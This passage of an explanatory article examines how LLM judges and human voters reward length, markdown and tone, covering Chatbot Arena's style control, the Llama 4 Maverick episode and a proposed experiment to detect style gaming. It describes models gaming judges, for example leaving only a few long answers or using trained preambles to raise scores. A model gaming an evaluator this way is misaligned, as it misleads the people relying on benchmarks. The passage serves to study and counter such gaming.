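Length balancing fails badly because a few answers can determine half the score. If a model games the metric by leaving only a few answers longer than the baseline's, and the judge prefers all of them, those answers contribute 50 points however badly the model does on the rest. Length normalisation resists truncation best, but it corrects less for verbosity.

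### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The same regression can include other features. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators, then a research group called LMSYS, added four of them to the Bradley–Terry model behind the rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calls this *style control*. The features are an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold passages. The probability that model $A$ beats model $B$ becomes

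$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right).$$

Here $\xi$ is a model's strength, $f_k$ is the value of a feature such as length, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the vote. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects together, and the leaderboard ranks models by their strengths alone.

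Dividing the difference in length between two answers by their combined length makes the difference proportional. A 20-token difference gives a fraction of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. AlpacaEval's correction treats both differences alike.

Style control also differs from length control by estimating one set of style effects for all models. Because these effects are estimated from everyone's votes, no single model can easily distort them, so truncating answers should achieve much less here. The disadvantage is that the correction subtracts the same amount for a given difference in length, whether a model uses the extra words well or badly.

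LMSYS estimated the effects with all four features, with markdown alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

If each feature is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins 56% of the time, and an answer with one standard deviation more headers wins 50.6% of the time. The effect of lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so most of their apparent effect comes from appearing in long answers.

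For example, suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes and its answers are one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$ in strength. Length accounts for 0.249 of that lead, which leaves 0.156, or a win rate of 54%.

Some well-known models changed rank substantially. Five models on the leaderboard started in sixth place because models with statistically similar scores can share a rank.

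| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

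Length has the largest effect on votes, but correcting for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus much further than correcting for length alone. Both can be true because how far a model moves depends on both the size of the effect and how unusual the model's style is. Opus may have used far less formatting than its rivals without writing much shorter answers. Correcting for markdown alone also removes some of the effect of length, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

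These votes come from people, so the results also show that people, as well as LLM judges, tend to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM judge, later added style control too, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a directory entry that reproduces the project's documentation. The style effects estimated on such a benchmark reflect its judge's preferences. Judges differ widely in how much they favour markdown, so an operator who switches judges has to estimate the effects again.

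### Adding tone, and other later changes

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their expressive style, fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

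Length again had by far the largest effect, at 0.238. A very positive tone had an effect of 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026, while emoji had almost no effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which suggests a much larger effect of tone, but this raw win rate doesn't adjust for which model wrote each answer or how long it was. If recent models are both better and more cheerful, some of those wins are due to the quality of the answers rather than their tone.

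Tone isn't always separable from substance. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, and Chen and colleagues think this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. A harsh answer to such a request does what the user asked, so correcting for negative tone would remove some of the credit for following the request.

Style control became the default view on the main leaderboard in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a project that uses the same rating method. With style control, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of votes when their answers don't differ in style. The operators, now a company called Arena, still publish the history of their text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the correction. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also adjusts for length and markdown, and for how long the answer takes to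 load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

Arena, then called LMArena, reported that style effects were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025 (LMArena, 2025). But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently in web search than in ordinary chat, so the company made the uncorrected ranking the default for web search in August 2025.

Arena has also extended the regression beyond style. In 2026, it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and found two new biases in the votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias in May. Correcting for the left-hand position is safer than correcting for length, because an answer's place on the screen is unrelated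 to its quality.

### Whether the correction removes substance too

The main objection to these corrections is that longer or better organised answers are sometimes better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step answer is longer and also more likely to be right. The regression has no measure of quality apart from the votes, so it can treat the benefit of careful reasoning as an effect of length.

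A simplified version of the formula shows the problem. Let $\Delta L$ be the difference in length between two answers, $g$ the judge's preference for length itself, and $c$ the improvement in substance that comes with each extra unit of length. If $\Delta Q_0$ is the difference in substance that has nothing to do with length, the verdict depends on

$$\Delta Q_0 + c\,\Delta L + g\,\Delta L = \Delta Q_0 + (c+g)\,\Delta L.$$

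The data determine only the sum $c + g$. Suppose the sum is 0.25 and two models are otherwise equal, but one writes answers that are one unit longer. That model wins 56% of the time, and the correction reduces this to 50%. If the extra text is padding, $c$ is zero and the correction is right. If the extra text consists of useful steps and the judge has no length bias, $g$ is zero and the correction removes a deserved lead. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't distinguish the two.

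The error can also go the other way. A model may write more on questions it can't answer well, which makes its longest answers its worst. In that case $c$ is negative, the regression underestimates the judge's length bias, and the correction leaves a verbose model with some of its unearned score. AlpacaEval's difficulty term reduces this error only to the extent that the same questions are hard for the baseline.

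Experiments are the best way to answer this objection. In the padding tests, many judges preferred the longer answer even though it contained nothing new, so $g$ is above zero for those judges. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and markdown for the same reason. If a website showed some voters an answer with headings and others the same answer without them, any difference in votes would be due to the headings alone. An operator could then subtract that effect instead of an effect estimated from ordinary answers.

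Without such trials, leaderboard rankings with and without style control are most useful together. If a model leads a rival in both, a preference for length or markdown is unlikely to explain its lead. If it leads only without style control, its lead depends on features that may or may not have helped the reader.

Comparisons with ground-truth benchmarks haven't settled whether these corrections make rankings a better guide to capability. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 127,092 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French voting website. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven capability benchmarks in the study, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The seven results all use the same votes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The study found no sign that the correction helped,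 but it can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

The other limitation is that a regression corrects only for the features it includes. Style control didn't correct for a cheerful tone until someone measured tone, and BITE's edited answers kept almost all of their lead. Adding features won't necessarily solve this, because each new one may overlap with substance, as a negative tone did, and developers can look for a feature that hasn't been included yet.

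### Changing what the judge has to decide

Zheng and colleagues found that giving a judge a reference answer makes it much less likely to accept a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, because it no longer has to solve the problem while reading a persuasive mistake. The method requires questions with definite answers, and a wrong reference can mislead the judge.

Giving the judge a reference solution doesn't stop it from rewarding presentation. Alazraki and colleagues trained preambles that raised maths scores even though the judge had reference solutions. A grade out of 10 lets the judge reward a clear layout even when it has the correct answer. References should protect a benchmark best when the judge only has to decide whether an answer matches.

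Rubrics also narrow the judge's task, but they leave part of the problem to whoever writes the criteria. Criteria that mostly reward including more content, like those in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, can encourage longer answers. Giving more weight to criteria that penalise errors and irrelevant material might prevent this. Soumik's results for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that a rubric doesn't reliably remove a judge's preference for formatting either.

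Training a model specifically to judge doesn't guarantee neutrality. JudgeLM still favoured a model fine-tuned on biased answers, and Lamparth and colleagues found that length corrections to reward models can overshoot. A useful trained judge would reward extra length only when it adds something, so tests need some pairs of answers where the extra length adds something and some where it doesn't.

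Having a helper model remove the style from answers before the judge reads them worked much better against BITE than style control did. This also handles features that nobody listed in a regression, as long as the helper recognises them as style. But it requires another model call for every answer, and the helper may change the content by mistake. It would also be unfair to a model that wrote a table because the user asked for one.

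For models that act as agents, operators can score what the model did instead of how its answer reads. Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses signs such as whether users download the files a model produces, ask it to try again or have to correct it. The leaderboard still uses an LLM judge, which since October has examined each command a model runs and decided whether the command failed because of the model's mistake. It replaced simple rules that counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. Because the judge now assesses a specific event, headings and a friendly tone in the final answer should matter much less.

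Narrow measures can still reward the wrong thing. The first version of Arena's score for commands measured how quickly a model recovered after an error, so a model that made no errors got no credit. Arena's score for responding to corrections had a similar flaw, because a model that made more mistakes had more chances to fix them. Arena changed both scores in autumn 2026 to give credit for getting things right the first time.

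## How far judge scores track capability

Even when no developer is gaming a benchmark, a judge score depends on what a model knows, how well it reasons, whether it does what the user asked, and how it writes. If capability accounted for most of the differences between models, judge scores would rank them much as answer-key tests such as MMLU do. Among leading models in 2024, the two kinds of ranking agreed only loosely. Part of that gap is legitimate, because judge-graded benchmarks are designed to predict what people prefer and MMLU isn't, although those preferences also depend on style.

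### Eight leading models

Feuer and colleagues compared the results of eight top-performing models on four benchmarks. Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and Chatbot Arena uses human votes, while LiveBench and HELM (a collection of tests from Stanford University) rely on known answers. The paper gives no margins of error, but a standard formula for the 95% interval of a correlation $r$ across $n$ models provides them:

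$$\tanh\left(\mathrm{artanh}\, r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

| Benchmarks | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

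With only eight models, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very close one. The overlapping intervals slightly understate the evidence that the correlations differ, because the same eight models appear in every row. Williams's test, which accounts for this, gives p ≈ 0.07 for the difference between LiveBench's correlations with HELM and with Arena-Hard, and p ≈ 0.24 for the difference between Arena-Hard's correlations with Chatbot Arena and with LiveBench. The pattern is plausible, but these data alone don't establish it.

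Feuer and colleagues also swapped Arena-Hard's carefully filtered questions for questions from popular non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking hardly changed. They infer that the judge's scores depend only modestly on the subject. This could mean that the judge mostly rewards style, or that the better models are better at everything.

### Why the choice of models matters

The same judge can look like an excellent guide to capability or a useless one, depending on which models are in the comparison. Suppose again that the judge score is $J = Q + T$, that a ground-truth benchmark measures $Q$ perfectly, and that style is unrelated to substance. If $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations of substance and style across the models, the correlation between the two benchmarks is

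$$r = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_T^2}}.$$

The correlation between judge scores and capability is 0.97 when models differ four times as much in substance as in style, and 0.45 when they differ half as much in substance as in style. Comparisons ranging from small old models to the current leaders resemble the first case. Fine-tunes of a single base model resemble the second, because they share most of their knowledge and differ mainly in how they answer.

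Correlations calculated from published scores are higher across a wide range of models than among versions of the same model. Across the ten models that Zheng and colleagues tested on both benchmarks, from LLaMA-7B to GPT-4, the correlation between MT-Bench and MMLU is 0.78. Among the four fine-tunes of LLaMA-7B, it is 0.35. Among the six versions of Llama-3-8B in Feuer and colleagues' DPO experiment, the correlation between Arena-Hard and world knowledge is −0.62. Four or six models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, and random error in the scores matters more when models are close in ability. Even so, a developer choosing between two ways of training the same model can't rely on a high correlation measured across a wide range of models.

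### SOS-Bench and the amount of training data

Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks that have known answers into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) to measure progress without relying on a judge's preferences. It has 152,380 questions and gives three scores.

| Score | Questions | Examples of the tests included |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, hard MATH problems |
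| Instruction following | 740 | IFEval |
| Safety | 129,090 | BBQ (social bias), StrongREJECT (harmful requests) |

Feuer and colleagues treat the scores for knowledge, instruction following and safety as measures of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, respectively. Knowledge is the weakest match, since a model can know a great deal and still mislead people, and the researchers accept that honesty involves more than knowledge. The questions are also very unevenly distributed. Only 740 measure instruction following, which explains that score's wide margins of error, and BBQ alone supplies 45% of the safety questions.

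The researchers then compared versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on datasets of different sizes. Models with more training data scored higher on all three parts of SOS-Bench, with the largest gains in instruction following. Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow this pattern. For example, the model trained on Tulu's 330,000 examples beat the one trained on UltraChat's 200,000 on all three ground-truth scores, but not on Arena-Hard.

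This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the datasets also differed in content, but size alone was not enough. The model trained on Replete Coder, a programming dataset with 2.8 million examples, scored 5.3% on coding. The model trained on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset with 400,000 examples, scored 12.6%, and the one trained on Bagel, a general dataset with 4 million, scored 18.6%. These coding scores have margins of error of 4 to 7 points, but Feuer and colleagues found the same advantage for varied data in other subjects. Training on random subsets of one dataset would separate size from variety. The Vicuna comparison came closer to that, and there too the judge score barely rose as the data grew.

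### The case for measuring preference

Defenders of judge-graded benchmarks can reply that a weak correlation with MMLU is not a defect, because MMLU misses much of what makes an assistant useful. For example, the base model LLaMA-13B and the smaller assistant Vicuna-7B have about the same MMLU score, but Vicuna-7B scores more than twice as high on MT-Bench. A judge benchmark that correlated perfectly with MMLU would miss such differences too, and would be redundant.

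In the 2023 paper that popularised LLM judges, Zheng and colleagues recommended using MT-Bench alongside tests of knowledge, because no single benchmark could determine a model's quality. They also said that the small Vicuna dataset taught a style GPT-4 preferred without improving MMLU scores much. Later critics repeated this warning.

The format of an answer can also affect scores on tests graded against an answer key. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout on the firm's index from 36 to 43. The model hadn't changed, but the increase was larger than the four-point gap between the index's leader and Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's larger model.

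The defence works as long as people read judge scores as predictions of preference, but researchers often claim more. Feuer and colleagues found papers that relied mainly on preference benchmarks but claimed better reasoning, greater accuracy or less harm. In their survey of 19 published training methods, the main papers for eight reported only LLM-judge results, including seven of the ten methods from 2024. A judge score can't support a claim about accuracy unless somebody also checks the answers.

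### How style affects human raters

The defence also assumes that human preferences are a sound target. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less.

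In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or assertively. They checked 300 examples of each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowd workers'. The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Tone therefore affected how people judged the facts as well as how much they liked the answer.

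Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. This is weaker evidence, because good answers may also warrant an assertive tone. The researchers' own annotations are an imperfect standard too, since the annotators knew what the study was about.

Another check in the same study suggests why raters make these mistakes. Crowd workers were shown some answers that the same model had written for a different request. They rightly marked these down for relevance, but also for factual accuracy, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression evidently lowered their accuracy ratings, much as GPT-4o's scores for correctness and style moved together.

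Education or training reduces the effect of style, but not reliably. In Wu and Aji's planted-error experiment, crowd workers rated a long answer with about three major errors at 1025 and a short correct one at 970, which implies that the flawed answer would win 58% of the time. Experts rated the flawed answer at 892 and the correct one at 1029, which implies that the correct answer would win 69% of the time. These experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no particular knowledge of the subjects. Asking crowd workers to judge accuracy separately did not significantly improve their judgments, although it had helped GPT-4.

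The groups in that study also disagreed more than the high agreement on MT-Bench would suggest. GPT-4 had written every answer, so the pairs lacked the large differences in ability that make agreement easy on MT-Bench. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.08 with the crowd and 0.09 with GPT-4, while agreement between GPT-4 and Claude-1 was 0.51. Judges can agree because they share preferences, as these two models did, so their agreement does not prove that they are right.

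LLM judges can agree with experts more than crowd workers do. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers' median ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources had an agreement of −0.35 with experts' ratings, which is worse than chance. Gemma 3, an open model, had an agreement of 0.65. Both LLM judges in the study also agreed with the experts more than the crowd workers did on coherence and relevance. On fluency, both judges and the crowd workers had negative agreement with the experts.

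*What Users Cannot See* (2026) found a smaller advantage with replies to people in emotional distress. Agreement with the experts' average rating ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 for LLM judges and from 0.41 to 0.53 for the average rating of lay raters. Individual lay raters agreed with one another far less. In another study of such conversations, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the replies that experts considered dismissive. That percentage depends partly on how many crowd workers rated each reply, because with more raters, at least one is more likely to disagree with the experts.

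A judge that departs from popular opinion isn't necessarily wrong. But human raters can't always determine whether it's right, because the judge may influence them. When experts disagreed with GPT-4 in the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them.

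### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation came second on Chatbot Arena, while the version that developers could download ranked far lower. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published with the release on April 5, reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Testers soon noticed that this version behaved differently from the downloadable one.

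The site's operators, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they called the model "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They also changed their policy. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that their rules had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental.

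The published comparisons contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When the ranking controlled for style, the experimental model fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder. The released version ranked 32nd on April 12. Many models had nearly equal scores, so the fall was smaller than the rank suggests.

People cast the votes in the Llama 4 episode, so it is evidence about human preferences, not LLM judges. It also isn't a clear case of style gaming, because the extra training may have improved the substance of the experimental model's answers as well as their style. Outsiders couldn't run ground-truth tests on that model because Meta didn't release it, which Interconnects' *Llama 4* criticised. Style control accounts for only three of the thirty places between the two versions, but it doesn't measure every feature of style, and the experimental model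 also dropped when the correction included tone and emoji.

The released model did better on tests with known answers than its place on Chatbot Arena might suggest. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points at launch, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four fewer than DeepSeek's V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time. On Fiction.live's test of long stories, however, it answered only 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Voters on Chatbot Arena had little chance to discover this weakness, since the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters.

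Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants may also have raised the experimental model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena before the release. To test the effect of repeated entries, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them, although the difference was within the margins of error of about 20 points. If 27 equally good variants each had a margin of that size, the top one would score about 20 points above their true level by luck.

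Testing several variants can also find one that people really prefer, so the advantage is not all luck. When the researchers tested two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

### Ground-truth tests after MMLU

MMLU can no longer show which leading model is more capable. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, already close to human experts, and Artificial Analysis has since dropped even the harder MMLU-Pro. Scores from Epoch AI show that several tests that were difficult for Llama 4 Maverick no longer separate the leading models either.

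| Test | Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | Best score listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 73% | 98% |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | 28% | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 4% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 0% | 96% |

No single test has replaced MMLU. Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond for factual and academic questions and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for practical work, among other tests. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, which can place old and new models on the same scale even after scores on individual tests top out.

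A saturated test is a poor standard for checking judge scores. If models score around 98% on a test with 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Differences of a point are mostly noise, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate weakly with the test results. A fair comparison needs ground-truth tests on which the models still differ clearly.

The correlations that Feuer and colleagues reported come from 2024 models and may not hold today. Better judges should reward padding less, but leading models are also closer in ability, so style can more easily change their ranking. The more recent comparison in *What Wins a Vote?* doesn't settle whether the correlations still hold, because it uses human votes instead of an LLM judge.

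### An experiment to detect style gaming

A convincing experiment would take one base model, change its training, and measure it before and after with both a judge and answer keys. Singh and colleagues came close. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to the Arena-Hard questions with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

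| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Chatbot Arena's kind of question. Style could have produced them, but so could better answers to the requests users make there, which MMLU doesn't test. The experiment didn't match the answers for length or have experts read them, so its results fit either explanation.

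A stronger version would train two copies of the base model on the same questions, with answers that make the same claims. One set of answers would have the length, headings and tone that judges score highly, and the other would be plain. Repeating the training several times for each set would show how much scores vary by chance. At least one judge should be a model that played no part in writing or selecting the training data, so that one judge's quirks can't explain the whole gain. The ground-truth tests should cover the same subjects as the judge's questions, leave room for scores to rise and accept a correct answer in any reasonable format.

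The models would answer the judge's questions twice, once freely and once within the same narrow range of lengths. Setting the range in advance is better than selecting pairs that happen to match in length, because those pairs may come from unusual questions. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) selected matching pairs to compare fact-checks by people and by a model. It is also a useful precedent for blinding, since its 99 participants saw the pairs in shuffled order and didn't know that AI was involved.

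The readers in this experiment should be subject experts with time to check the claims. They shouldn't know which copy wrote an answer or what the researchers expect. They should grade correctness and completeness separately from overall preference, ideally with the formatting removed for the first two. The combination of results would distinguish the main explanations.

| Judge score | Ground-truth tests | Experts' grades for substance | Most likely explanation |
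|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged | Style gaming |
| Higher | Unchanged | Higher | Better answers in ways the tests don't cover |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Better use of knowledge or greater capability |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | Style gaming at the expense of substance |

Researchers can call capability unchanged only if their study could have detected a change that matters. If experts truly preferred the substance of one copy's answers 55% of the time, researchers would need about 780 comparisons with a clear winner to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The experts in Wu and Aji's study made 200 comparisons, spread across 12 kinds of answer.
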